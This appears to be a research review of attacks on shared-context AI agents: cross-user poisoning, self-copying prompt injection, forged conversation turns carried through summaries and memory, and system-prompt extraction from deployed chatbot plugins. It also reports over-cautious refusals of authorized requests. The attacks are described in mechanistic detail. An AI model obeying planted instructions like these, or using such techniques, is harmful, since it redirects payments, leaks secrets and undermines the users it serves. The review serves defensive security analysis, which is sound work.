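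The results don't show that prohibitions in general fade, since most of the fading comes from one ban. At turn 25, Mistral still obeyed another ban, on the word "however", in every report. Qwen added a required closing tag in fewer than half of its reports at every depth. Gamage kept rule-by-rule records for only four of the 12 models, and nobody has yet repeated the test with rules about payments or passwords.

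If the pattern extended to such rules, it would help the attacker. The planted house rule tells the buying agent to do something, while a company's safeguard might tell it never to pay an unfamiliar account. A long conversation could then weaken the safeguard and leave the planted rule intact.

But the requirements may have lasted because each report or message containing the incident number gave the model a fresh example to copy, while a missing bullet point leaves no such example. Gamage's design cannot separate this from the effect of age. Nobody had followed the house rule before turn 15, so no earlier payments reinforced it, although a copy in the planning agent's notes might have done so.

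In Gamage's data, failures increased with the number of tokens in the context, and the turn number predicted almost nothing once the analysis controlled for token count. The kind of text also mattered. Adding about 10,000 tokens of cloud-computing tool descriptions caused more failures, but neutral padding of similar length accounted for only 38% of that increase in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none of it in Llama 3.3 70B. Twelve short messages about deliveries might therefore do little to reduce turn 3's influence on a model's output.

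*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) describes attacks on the memory of two agent programs, Claude Code and OpenClaw, both running the 2026 model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In several configurations, the attacks still succeeded at high rates when the triggering request came after five harmless interactions. Together with Wang's results, this suggests that an instruction to do something can survive at least a short stretch of ordinary work. None of these tests covers the weeks or months that a company might keep a channel open.

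### Other agents and legitimate users

Wang ran one experiment with a group of agents. A planner, an executor, a specialist and a validator worked in sequence, each passing its output to the next. Over 100 runs, contamination rose from 40% at the first stage to 75% at the last. That is a factor of 1.9, whereas the conference abstract had reported a factor of 3. Contamination can evidently build up as agents pass work along. But these agents did not all read one transcript, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when every agent directly reads both the planted words and the other agents' reactions to them.

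These experiments include almost no legitimate users. In ChatInject, the competition and Ye and colleagues' agent tests, the hostile instruction is in outside content, and the agent should ignore any instruction there. The contractor, by contrast, is allowed to give the agents some instructions, such as which door to use for a delivery, so the buying agent also has to judge whether each instruction is within the contractor's authority.

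None of these experiments varies both who posts the house rule, the office manager or the contractor, and how much conversation comes before the payment. In a test that did, if the agent obeyed both people equally often, the problem would be that it fails to tell users apart. If it obeyed the contractor only after a long delay, the age of the message would be the more likely cause.

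## Experiments with one agent serving many people

Patlan and colleagues built MURMUR to study attackers who are legitimate users, like the contractor in the purchasing channel. In this test bed, one agent serves several groups of people. Later studies have tested similar agents without an attacker and with newer models.

### The MURMUR test bed

MURMUR adapts 111 tasks from other researchers' single-user benchmarks: 50 in airline customer service, 40 in an office workspace with email and calendars, and 21 in a Slack workspace. Patlan and colleagues divided the airline tasks between two people. In one example, a customer wants to know how many suitcases a booking allows, but only a travel companion knows the confirmation number, so the agent must get it from the companion. The office and Slack tasks still have one user each, who now talks to the agent over several messages.

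A session has four steps:

1. The software picks between one and five tasks and assigns each to its own users.
2. The attacker writes to the agent, which replies as it would to anyone.
3. The software picks one of the other users at random, and GPT-4.1-mini writes that user's next message from a description of the person and the task. The agent reads the whole transcript, makes its tool calls and replies. This repeats until every group has finished.
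4. The software checks what the agent did. The attack succeeds if the agent carried out the attacker's actions while serving somebody else. An honest task succeeds if the database ends up as the correct actions would have left it.

The scoring uses only the agent's actions, so nobody has to judge whether a reply sounds compromised. Patlan and colleagues describe cross-user poisoning as happening through ordinary-looking messages, but the attack they test is less realistic. They put every malicious goal into one fixed template that looks nothing like ordinary chat. The template contains forged turns, including an administrator's notice that replaces the agent's guidelines and a reply in which the assistant agrees. It also includes an instruction to apply the new rule to every later user without mentioning it. In the paper's full example, the attacker sends a second message that gets the agent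 to restate the rule.

The house rule at turn 3 has none of these features. MURMUR measures how often a conspicuous forgery succeeds when the other users never see it. An inconspicuous remark could succeed more or less often.

### Attack success

The first two columns of results below are averages over the three environments, where each session had one attack and one honest task. The last two columns compare cross-user poisoning with ordinary prompt injection on the Slack tasks. All four models date from 2025.

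| Model | Cross-user poisoning | With an input filter | Slack: prompt injection | Slack: cross-user poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69.4% | 43.3% | 1.9% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 51.0% | 30.7% | 3.8% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 18.8% | 6.8% | 1.9% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.9% | 56.3% | 1.0% | 98% |

The averages combine environments with very different rates. GPT-4.1-nano's rate was 47.3% on the airline tasks but 6.2% in the office workspace and 3% on Slack. In a separate test, it completed about half of the honest Slack tasks, so incompetence alone doesn't explain its low rate there.

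The filter was a classifier from the security company ProtectAI that looks for prompt injection in incoming messages. It helped most on the airline tasks, where GPT-4.1's rate fell from 81.3% to 30%, compared with 81.9% to 66% on Slack. The airline environment had only three malicious goals, so blocking one or two of them could account for most of that drop. The filter still missed many copies of a message that openly claims to replace the agent's instructions, and a house rule would give it even less to detect. Patlan and colleagues argue that a stricter filter that flags any instruction would be useless in a group where people give the agent instructions all day.

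To compare cross-user poisoning with prompt injection, the researchers kept the same malicious goals and used the standard attack from AgentDojo, which hides text in a tool's output. For Sonnet 4 on Slack, prompt injection succeeded 1.0% of the time and cross-user poisoning succeeded 98% of the time (95.2% in another of the paper's tables). They conclude that cross-user poisoning exploits confusion between users, which existing training against prompt injection doesn't address.

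That may be right, but the comparison changes the attack's wording as well as its route. Recent models resist the well-known templates. In *AgentDyn* (2026), three standard templates succeeded in at most 5.0% of attempts against GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and hand-written attacks adapted to the scenario reached only 5.6%. MURMUR's template is more elaborate, and Chang and colleagues had found that forged dialogue can make an injection in a tool's output more effective. A better control would put MURMUR's template in a tool output, or send AgentDojo's text as a user's message. The instruction hierarchy also ranks users above tool outputs, so a well-trained model should obey a user more often than a tool output even if it never confuses one user with another.

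### Five tasks at once

Patlan and colleagues also ran sessions with one attack and five honest tasks. Of the attacks that succeeded at all, most reached at least four of the five tasks: 58% on Slack, 54% in the office workspace and 60% in the airline environment. The shares that reached all five were 39%, 44% and 27%, respectively.

But the majority depends on Sonnet 4. Adding up the paper's counts by model gives a much more uneven picture:

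| Model | Sessions | Attack reached at least one task | Attack reached at least four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 103 | 103 | 87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 103 | 72 | 44 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 103 | 69 | 20 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 103 | 35 | 8 |

Excluding Sonnet 4, the attack reached four or more tasks in 41% of successful sessions. It persisted longer in more capable models, perhaps because they are better at following a standing instruction. The template explicitly asks for persistence, so these figures measure how long an agent keeps applying a rule to everyone, not how often a request meant for one task affects another.

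The researchers also report that the average number of compromised tasks rises as they add tasks to a session. Some of that increase is expected because a session with more tasks has more that can be compromised.

Without an attack, sharing a transcript had a modest effect on performance. GPT-4.1 completed an average of 67% of tasks when given one at a time, 72% with two, about 67% with three or four, and 62% with five. It made 6.8 tool calls per task when given one at a time, 5.6 with four, and 6.1 with five. Patlan and colleagues suggest that some shared context saves work, while too much causes confusion that the agent has to recover from. The results are compatible with this explanation, but the differences are too small to establish it. On Slack, which has 21 tasks, the rise from 76.2% to 85.7% amounts to two tasks, and the result with five at once is one task below the starting point.

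### Roles and speakers

The paper explains all these results by proposing that models condition on roles, not on individual speakers. Messages from different people share the role "user", so the attacker's rule would blend with everyone else's requests. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* makes a similar point about training data, which normally puts every instruction under one user role. Memory software has a related problem. *SpeakerMem-R1* (2026) cites three benchmarks on which general-purpose memory systems did substantially worse in multi-party or long conversations.

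MURMUR can't confirm this explanation, because Patlan and colleagues observed the agents' behavior but didn't measure how the models represent speakers. Their template is also written as a notice from an administrator. A model that tracked every speaker correctly but treated the forged notice as genuine would make the same tool calls. Ye and colleagues' work on role confusion shows that models misjudge roles.

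*Whose Credential Is It?* (So, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly, using agents that share a memory of past logins. Even without an attacker, such an agent can use a password it saved while serving Alice to do a task for Bob. The researchers replaced one of the current user's saved passwords with another person's valid one and varied only how the accompanying note described it. They tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, in a simulated world of apps.

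Models can use individual identities, since naming the password's owner nearly eliminated the misuse. Agents acted in the wrong person's account in 92 of 305 runs when the note described an earlier session without saying whose it was, but in only one when the same note named the owner. Four models produced nearly all of the 92 cases, while the other three rarely acted in the wrong account with either version of the note. The effect also held when usernames were phone numbers, so the agents weren't just matching a name to a similar username.

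Some ways of naming the owner worked much better than others. When notes presented the password as a saved record, an owner tag at the end of the line cut Grok 4.7's misuse from 28 of 35 runs to none, but Sonnet 5's only from 31 to 28. The models also acted on false names. When a note wrongly named the current user as the owner, DeepSeek misused the password in 13 of 35 runs and Sonnet 5 in 19.

These results rule out the strongest version of the explanation, at least for these 2026 models, because the models can tell people apart when the text clearly connects an item to its owner. The results still fit a weaker version, in which models don't reliably keep people apart when the software leaves that connection out or puts it in an awkward place.

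Agent software often doesn't give the model a stable identifier for the person writing. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) traced what four related open-source agent programs tell the model about that person and found that none passed on such an identifier. One gave the model a chat number and a first name, and another kept a stable identifier internally but dropped it before calling the model. A stable identifier can help an agent detect impersonation. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), human testers tried to impersonate an agent's owner on Discord. The agent caught the impostor in the original channel by checking the user ID, but accepted the same false identity in a different channel.

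Knowing who wrote a message isn't enough to decide whether to obey it, because a house rule may properly apply to everybody even though a password belongs to one person. To recognize that turn 3 is improper, the buying agent would need to know that guests can't set payment rules.

Siu and colleagues tested this kind of knowledge on ten models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each test paired a request from a user who had permission with an identical request from one who didn't. To get a pair right, the model had to carry out the first request and not the second. Without information about permissions, the models couldn't distinguish the two requests and got 4.9% of pairs right through random variation. With a list of the user's permissions, they got 51.8% right.

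Much of the remaining error came from excessive caution. When given the fullest information, models avoided 86% of unauthorized actions across all the benchmark's scenarios but completed only 63% of authorized ones. Each session had only one user, so the benchmark tests whether a model can apply permissions, not whether it can track them through a group conversation.

### Contamination without an attacker

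The best evidence about ordinary-looking messages comes from an experiment with no attacker. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, studied unintentional cross-user contamination, in which an agent wrongly applies to one user something that was right for another. They wrote 34 reasonable conventions that a user might establish with an agent, paired each with up to three later tasks from other users, and ran every pair three times. They used only tasks that the agent completed correctly without the convention.

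The conventions were of three types:

- **Semantic:** what a term means. One user asks the agent to post meeting notes in the Slack channel #general. The agent replies that #general is for official announcements and suggests #random instead, and the user agrees. When another user later asks for a survey in the most populous channel, the agent posts it in #random, although #general has more members.
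- **Transformation:** how to process or present information. One user likes summaries that end with an action item, and the agent adds one to somebody else's summary.
- **Procedural:** how to do a job. One user agrees that messages containing links are usually automated and shouldn't count as activity. The agent then leaves them out when another user asks for a ranking by total messages.

Nine of the conventions were for MURMUR's Slack environment, where the agent reads the full shared history. The others were for EHRAgent, which writes code to query hospital records and keeps a shared memory of past questions and solutions. It worked on two medical datasets, eICU and MIMIC-III. The agent was always GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The table gives the share of later runs whose output changed because of the convention:

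| Data | Semantic | Transformation | Procedural | Overall | Overall with sanitizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | 83.3% | 20.0% | 66.7% | 57.4% | 6% |
| eICU | 88.9% | 66.7% | 63.6% | 70.7% | 33% |
| MIMIC-III | 59.3% | 68.9% | 44.4% | 59.6% | 41% |

Yang and colleagues' design can't support their claim that the problem is prevalent. They wrote the conventions to cause errors and chose later tasks related to them, so the rates measure how often GPT-4o fails once such a situation arises. How often it arises in a real workplace is unknown. In a study of shared passwords, So and colleagues found a large gap between how often agents retrieved another user's login and how often they used it. Another user's login was among the retrieved notes for 84.7% of the apps a task needed, but in tests with naturally retrieved notes, the agents used such a login in at most 3 of 60 runs.

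The sanitizer is a language model that rewrites each interaction before the software stores it, removing personal preferences and local conventions. It worked well on Slack, where the convention existed only as text in the conversation. In EHRAgent, it removed the convention from the text description but not from the saved code, which the agent then reused. A better sanitizer could find a rounding rule, which is one function call, but a procedure could be harder to find because it can shape the whole program.

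Many of these errors would be hard for a user to notice. On eICU, 98% of the failures without the sanitizer were wrong answers that the agent gave confidently. On MIMIC-III, which has more complicated tables, 41% of failures produced no answer at all, so the user could at least see that something had gone wrong.

A filter that looks for malicious intent would find none in these conversations. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) describes a similar problem for personal agents, whose stored state can drift over chats with a single user. In the purchasing channel, the contractor might honestly have been describing how their firm pays for small orders, and the buying agent could still have sent the toner money to the wrong account. Whether a turn causes harm depends on whether the agent applies it outside its scope. The scope is hard to tell from the words alone, since "always include an action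 item" could be one person's taste or a team's policy.

Intent still affects how bad the damage is, because an attacker can pick the most profitable rule and reword it until it works, while an honest colleague will usually help undo a mistake.

### Conflicting instructions and newer models

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* tests 26 models on situations in which users openly disagree or have different rights. In one test, a model receives requests from 2 to 10 users with stated authority levels and must choose which to accept. The score penalizes both accepting a request it should refuse and refusing one it should accept. In another, it guards a confidential resource over up to ten rounds of conversation, and must serve the authorized users while refusing the rest. Some of the results for 2026 models were:

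| Model | Choosing which requests to accept | Withholding from unauthorized users | Serving authorized users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96.9 | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 75.6 | 97.6 | 74.8 |

The best recent models are good at choosing which user to follow when the prompt ranks the users, but they have more trouble carrying out the chosen instructions when users disagree. GPT-5.6-Sol satisfied 94.2% of the requirements when requests were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted, while GLM-5.3 fell only from 94.2% to 91.2%. Models can also get worse at withholding information during a conversation. Claude Sonnet 5's score for this fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth.

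These scores are weak evidence of how a model would handle the house rule. The prompt labels every request with its author and authority, and the test of choosing between users takes a single turn. In the purchasing channel, nobody has stated the contractor's rank, and the request for toner doesn't contradict the rule, so a model that scored 100 on these tests could still pay the wrong account.

A model played the users in the access tests. Replacing that model changed the scores for withholding information by about five points or less in all three agents the researchers checked. They also reran the tests on four older models with only one user talking to the agent. All four served authorized users better in this setup, which suggests that the presence of suspicious users makes an agent refuse legitimate requests.

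The effect of other users' presence on secrecy varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by 20.2 points over the conversation when other users were present and by 6.6 points when only the attacker was. GPT-5.2, by contrast, never leaked when other users were present but leaked in 32% of conversations with the attacker alone.

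## Experiments with several agents reading the same transcript

In the purchasing channel, the contractor's rule can reach the buying agent through turn 3, a copy in the planning agent's notes, or a summary. If the company cleaned up by deleting turn 3, it would close only the first route. Researchers have tested all three routes, but seldom with an instruction as ordinary as the contractor's.

### Instructions that copy themselves

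In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) tested whether a hostile document could take over agents that never open documents. The first agent in a chain read an email, PDF or web page, and later agents, such as a strategist, a summarizer and an editor, refined its output. The hostile text contained instructions for each agent to drop its assigned task, do a job suited to its tools, and copy the whole text into its reply so that the next agent would read it too. In the data-theft version, one agent fetched personal records and added them to the text, and an agent that could write code then sent the records to the attacker.

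Lee and Tiwari compared the copying attack with a simpler one, which the first agent passed on without being asked to copy it. They tested both on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo with two kinds of message history. When all agents had the complete history, copying raised the success rate of scams, malware links and manipulated content by only about 14% on GPT-4o, but roughly tripled it on GPT-3.5 Turbo. For data theft with more than three agents, the simpler attack worked better. When agents had only partial histories from their predecessors, the copying attack succeeded about 20% less often, and the simpler one rarely got past the second agent.

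These results suggest that an attacker mainly needs agents to repeat an instruction when the software doesn't already send it to all of them. The house rule at turn 3 reaches every agent through the shared transcript, even though it contains no request to pass it on.

Hostile text can also fail to spread when agents have separate memories. Lee and Tiwari simulated a town in which GPT-4o agents talked in random pairs. Each agent had a private memory, from which the software retrieved three items at a time. One agent started with the hostile text, which reached everyone in a town of ten by turn 4.7 on average. Doubling the population added less than two turns. But the spread depended on a line in the text that got the model scoring memories for importance to give it the highest score. Without that line, the text scored 1.94 out of 10 and stopped spreading after three turns. A shared transcript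 does not filter text by importance in this way.

Later attacks have spread among more realistic agents. *AgentWorm* (2026) reports a 63% success rate for a self-copying attack on OpenClaw agents, tested with five models and over several hops. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), personal assistants had no shared transcript and couldn't message each other, so the instruction traveled in files that their users exchanged. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it reached 60% to 80% of the agents in the larger simulations, in chains of up to eight hops. The assistants' own copies lost detail at each hop, so the main version of the attack had them send every new file to an outside service that inserted a fresh copy. A shared transcript preserves the original wording without such a service.

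In all these attacks, the hostile text changes what several agents do, which makes it hard to tell how much one agent's message affects another. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) isolated this effect in teams of four agents with no attacker. The last agent had to choose whether to make a required check before acting, act without it, or do nothing. Zhu generated the other agents' work once, kept it fixed, and gave the last agent either the coordinator's real message, no message, or a neutral message in the same format. Zhu tested Claude Sonnet 5 and three open models.

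When a required condition was missing, the last agent broke the policy in 21.4% of cases with the real message, 5.0% with the neutral one and 1.0% with no message. In an exploratory analysis, the effect depended strongly on whether the coordinator had recommended the check or direct action. On other tasks, where only a teammate could explain how to get the necessary information, the real message raised the rate of safe completion by 74.2 percentage points. Zhu built the tasks to produce these contrasts, so the rates don't estimate how often real teams go wrong, but they do show that a teammate's recommendation alone can change an action. If the planning agent copied the house rule into its notes, the copy could therefore have its own influence.

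### Two robots in one model call

*When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) describes attacks on a team of two robots in a simulated kitchen. The robots, Alice and Bob, had 30 steps to put bread, lettuce and a tomato in the fridge. At each step, the control software made a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, with a prompt that contained Alice's observations followed by Bob's. The model replied with one action for each robot.

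The researchers added a false kitchen notice to one robot's observations. It described a mug and an egg as contaminated and asked for both to be broken. They counted the other robot as contaminated if it carried out at least one of the attacker's actions. Every condition had five runs:

| Robots | Robot whose observations had the notice | Contamination of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob | Alice | Bob in 100% of runs |
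| Alice and Bob | Bob | Alice in 0% |
| Alice and Bob, repeated later | Alice | Bob in 60% |
| Alice, Bob and Charlie | Alice | Bob in 60%, Charlie in 60% |
| Alice, Bob and Charlie | Charlie | Alice and Bob in 0% |

The notice could affect Bob because of the shared call. Bob's own observations were clean, but the model that chose Bob's actions had also read Alice's. When the researchers gave each robot a separate call, Bob's contamination fell to zero in five runs.

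Nagaraja and colleagues' explanation for the difference between the two directions is less convincing. They argue that when the notice is in Bob's observations, the model chooses Alice's action before it gets to the notice. But in the system they describe, the model receives the whole prompt before it writes any action, so the notice is in its input in both cases.

Another possibility is that the model tends to give extra jobs to robots later in the list. Bob did most of the breaking wherever the notice was. Bob averaged 2.0 hostile actions and Alice 0.6 when the notice was in Alice's observations, and 7.2 and 2.4 when it was in both robots' observations. Alice did most of the work on the food. The same tendency would explain the three-robot results. Listing the observations in one order and requesting the actions in the reverse order would help distinguish the two explanations, but the experiments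 kept a fixed order.

Five runs per direction are enough to suggest a real difference between the directions, but too few to establish the rates. If the direction made no difference, a split as complete as five out of five against zero out of five would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But a result of 100% in five runs is compatible with a true rate as low as 57%, and a result of 0% with a true rate as high as 43%. The same two-robot condition produced 100% in one phase of the study and 60% when repeated in another, or eight runs out of ten altogether. The data don't support Nagaraja and colleagues' conclusion that contamination per robot falls as teams grow. They base it on Bob's rate of 60% with a third robot present, but his rate was also 60% in the two-robot repeat.

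The attack was also hard to trace. In three of the five original runs with the notice in Alice's observations, the team carried out both the whole food task and the attack. Alice mostly kept working normally, so a monitor that checked only actions would have traced the attack to Bob, whose observations contained nothing hostile. In the purchasing channel, the buying agent would attract suspicion for the same reason.

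The main limit of this study as evidence about shared transcripts is that one model call controlled both robots, which is closer to one agent with two bodies than to two agents reading the same messages. Each agent in the purchasing channel gets its own call and system context, which could make it more or less likely to act on someone else's text.

### False answers in a group discussion

In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) used a setup much closer to the purchasing channel. Ten agents, each with its own model call, spent 16 rounds discussing a factual question, such as which city a painter was born in. Every agent spoke once per round and read the previous five rounds. In some runs, one or three of the agents were adversaries who kept arguing for the same false answer. After each round, the researchers asked every honest agent the question in a separate call that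 the other agents never saw.

Without an adversary, 0.6% of honest agents gave the false answer in private at the end. This rose to 44.8% with one adversary and 60.5% with three. These are averages over 143 questions and six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 4. With one adversary, the rate ranged from 19% to 74% depending on the model and question set.

Adding honest agents gave little protection on average. In a smaller test, 45.6% of honest agents ended up with the false answer when they were alone with an adversary, compared with 39.3% in the group of ten, a difference that was not statistically significant. The effect varied widely between models. In the group, the rate fell from 83.3% to 45.9% for GPT-OSS-120B but rose from 46.7% to 70.7% for Gemini. Each of these figures comes from only 30 questions, so designers have little basis for assuming that extra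 agents will either help or hurt.

Most of the change did not show in the discussion. With three adversaries, honest agents held the false answer in private on 51.6% of their turns but publicly endorsed it on only 19.7%. More often they ignored the claim or hedged. Even agents that still gave the true answer in private rejected the false one in the discussion on only 61.9% of their turns. A language model classified the public messages and could have missed some implicit endorsements, which would make the gap between private belief and public endorsement look larger than it was.

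The false answer also seemed to spread among the honest agents. An agent's chance of adopting it in a given round was 9% if no other honest agent had done so and 66% if at least five had. Huang and colleagues describe this as a cascade, in which honest agents pass on the adversaries' answer. That may be partly true, but some false answers are more believable than others. A believable one would convert many agents and be more likely to convert the next, even if the honest agents had no effect on each other. Because all the agents kept reading the adversaries' messages, the study can't separate the effect of the other honest agents from that of the answer's believability.

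The researchers measured what agents believed, judging by the answers they gave when asked privately, not whether they obeyed instructions. The adversaries didn't ask anyone to do anything, and the agents had no tools. The original question invited agents to use what they had heard in the discussion, so some might simply have been reporting it. When the researchers instead asked for the agent's own view, the rate with three adversaries fell only from 58.8% to 53.1% in the sample they rechecked.

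The buying agent could still pay the wrong account if it believed the house rule was a fact about the company, rather than an order from the contractor. The 44.8% figure doesn't predict how often that would happen, because the contractor mentions the rule once, while the adversaries repeated their claim for 16 rounds.

### What a summary keeps

*State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (Wang, Goyal et al., 2026) directly compared raw transcripts with summaries. Agents wrote 200 pairs of Reddit-style threads. The first agent to reply was hostile in one thread of each pair and constructive in the other. The remaining agents had neutral instructions, and everything else was the same within each pair. A classifier scored the later agents' messages for toxicity from 0 to 1. The study therefore measures how a hostile tone spreads, not how agents decide whether to obey an instruction.

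The researchers used two measures. The first is the average rise in the later agents' toxicity when the thread had a hostile start. The second, which they call the sub-threshold propagation gap, is meant to capture influence that a filter would miss. For a summary M, the next message v and a filter threshold τ, it is

SPG(τ) = E[tox(v) | tox(M) < τ, hostile start] − E[tox(v) | tox(M) < τ, constructive start]

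It compares only messages written after summaries that the filter would pass. With τ at 0.5, the results for GPT-4o-mini were:

| What later agents read | Average rise | Hidden gap |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.268 | – |
| Only the message they were answering | 0.166 | – |
| Only a summary | 0.012 | 0.097 |
| Summary and the message they were answering | 0.168 | 0.140 |
| The same, with summaries cleaned afterwards | 0.024 | 0.086 |
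| The same, with messages cleaned before summarizing | 0.007 | 0.0006 |

Agents that read the original messages picked up far more hostility than those that read only a summary. Every summary scored below the threshold, so a filter using it would have caught none of them. Rewriting the messages before the model summarized them nearly eliminated both effects, while rewriting only the finished summary left most of the hidden gap. Wang and colleagues conclude that systems should clean text before summarizing it.

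The evidence for hidden influence is weaker than that table suggests. The largest gap, 0.140, comes from agents that also read the message they were answering, so the summary wasn't their only source of hostility. In the summary-only condition, every summary was below the threshold, so the gap and the average rise should cover much the same messages. Yet the gap is eight times as large as the average rise, so it is unclear how much effect the summary alone had.

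The result also looked different on a second 2024 model, Llama-3.1-8B, where the gap with no defense was only 0.015, less than two standard errors from zero. Cleaning the summary reduced it to 0.003 and cleaning the transcript to 0.005, whereas on GPT-4o-mini cleaning the transcript left the smaller gap. Cleaning the transcript worked better on the average rise, which fell from 0.130 to 0.031. With both kinds of cleaning and some extra training, the average rise fell to 0.006. Cleaning early is sensible, but the claim that late cleaning fails depends mostly on results from one model.

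In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026), of the security company Pixee, tested whether an instruction can survive a summary. He studied nine open-source coding programs that summarize a long session and then continue from the summary. Before summarizing, five of them convert the conversation to plain text with a label in front of each message. An attacker can imitate the user's label in a file or web page that the agent reads, and so forge a user turn that approves a command.

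The summaries from those five programs recorded the forged approval as the user's own in 87% to 100% of runs, with 15 runs per program across three models. The other four programs keep each message's role in a separate field, and none of their 60 summaries attributed the approval to the user. In a related test on one of the five programs, the rate fell from 87% to 6% when the same text had no imitated label. Over five successive summaries in the same program, the share that attributed the forged approval to the user stayed at 67%.

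When the summary contained a forged approval, GPT-5.6 Terra ran the attacker's command in five of five runs after a session of about 26,000 tokens and in two of five after one of about 263,000. A genuine approval from the user produced the same counts, so the longer session seems to have made the agent more careful in general rather than better at recognizing forgeries.

Dabirsiaghi tested agents working alone and ran most of the tests of actions three to five times. The findings also concern forgery, which the contractor doesn't need. Even a program that keeps roles in a separate field could accurately list the house rule as a user's instruction in its summary.

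### Records of past successes

Some systems save whole conversations in which a team of agents succeeded and show them to agents as examples. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (Ahn and Chang, 2026) studies an attacker who belongs to such a team. Three agents debated multiple-choice questions over two rounds and decided by majority vote. The software saved the record of each question the team answered correctly, and retrieved the three most similar records before each new question.

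The malicious agent helped the team answer an earlier question correctly. It also added a false "correction" to its reply, worded to apply only to a particular later question, so it didn't spoil the current answer. When the later question came up, the software could then present the correction as part of a past success. Ahn and Chang measured how often the team switched from the right answer to the attacker's chosen wrong one. The results for GPT-5.4 nano, a 2026 model, on three sets of questions were:

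| Questions | Poisoned record and attacker present | Poisoned record, attacker absent | Attacker present, no poisoned record |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (reasoning) | 32.5% | 22.9% | 3.6% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 79.5% | 60.2% | 18.1% |
| MedMCQA (medicine) | 79.1% | 49.3% | 11.9% |

The middle column is the most relevant to a shared transcript, because the attacker had left and only the text could still influence the agents. The attack was weakest on MMLU-Pro, probably because agents can often work out those answers for themselves.

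Ahn and Chang attribute the difference to credibility. In the current debate, a claim comes from one agent and the others can challenge that agent, while a claim in a saved record seems to be backed by the whole team's success. In one of their examples, an agent acknowledged the evidence for the correct answer but still followed the record.

Their two conditions differ in more than credibility, though. The honest agents read a poisoned record before giving their first answer, but saw the attacker's direct claim only in the second round, after committing to an answer. The attacker could also plant the correction in up to three earlier tasks, so the agents might read it several times. A fairer test would show them the same text at the same point, with a label that described the earlier task as a failure or gave no outcome.

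G-Memory, a more selective memory system, reduced the attack's success rate to 22.2–39.5%, largely because it retrieved a poisoned record in little more than half of the cases. In the simpler system, 15.7–67.2% of attacks would have succeeded and escaped detection by an agent that audited the records afterwards. The attacker had advantages that a real one might lack, such as knowing the later question in advance. The simpler system also used an answer key to decide which records to save.

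A company has no set of correct answers to check its own purchasing decisions against. If its software saved the 20-turn conversation as an example of a month without complaints, the example would include the contractor's rule and a payment that appears to confirm it.

### Rereading, repeating and summarizing

The studies differ in which routes they leave open to later agents:

| Study | Can agents reread the original text? | Do agents repeat it? | Does a summary or record carry it? | Outcome |
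|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Tiwari, complete histories | Yes | Yes, if asked to | No | Hostile action |
| Lee and Tiwari, partial histories | Only some agents | Yes, if asked to | No | Hostile action |
| Nagaraja and colleagues, shared call | Yes | Not required | Shared memory may | Hostile action |
| Huang and colleagues | For five rounds | Yes | No | Private answer |
| Wang and colleagues | In some conditions | Yes, as tone | In some conditions | Toxicity |
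| Dabirsiaghi | No, once summarized | No | Yes | Forged approval kept or acted on |
| Ahn and Chang | Yes, inside a saved record | If the attacker is present | Yes | Wrong team answer |

Only two studies, one by Lee and Tiwari and one by Wang and colleagues, varied how much of the original conversation later agents could read. In both, influence was stronger when agents had the full history. This supports the idea that rereading is the main danger of a shared transcript, but one study used conspicuous attack text on 2024 models and the other measured tone.

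None of these experiments tracks an ordinary-looking instruction and then removes one of its routes to the agents at a time. In the purchasing channel, such a test would wait until the planning agent had copied the rule into its notes, then delete only turn 3 in some runs and only the copy in others. If the toner money still went to the contractor after turn 3 was deleted, the company would have to find every copy of the rule, including any paraphrase in a summary, before it could trust the channel again.

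## Observations of deployed systems

Most experiments so far have used systems that researchers built or configured for testing. Commercial products may have filters and permission checks that a test bed lacks, but they may also have bugs that the tests didn't simulate. Researchers have planted or forged conversation turns in several real products, usually on their own accounts or on a copy of the system.

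### Chatbots that trust the visitor's browser

The largest study of live systems, *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025), examined 17 plugins that site owners use to add chat windows to business websites. Each plugin connects the website to a commercial language model. The plugins appeared on 10,417 websites in a web crawl from August 2024.

Eight of the plugins kept the conversation history in the visitor's browser and gave the model whatever history the browser returned, without checking that it matched the real conversation. All eight accepted forged assistant turns, and seven also accepted forged system turns.

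About 8,000 websites used the eight plugins. Kaya and colleagues ran automated checks on three of the plugins, which accounted for about 6,800 of the sites. The chatbot worked on roughly 4,700 of those sites, with rates ranging from 53% to 96% depending on the plugin.

The researchers then tried to make the chatbots on 300 randomly chosen sites that used the most popular plugin reveal their system prompts, the standing instructions from each site's owner. Asking for the prompt worked on 1% of the sites. Adding a forged system turn that told the model to comply worked on 56%, and a forged assistant turn worked on 55%. In total, 219 of the 300 chatbots revealed their instructions. The researchers had no original prompts for comparison, so they judged by hand whether each reply looked like a system prompt.

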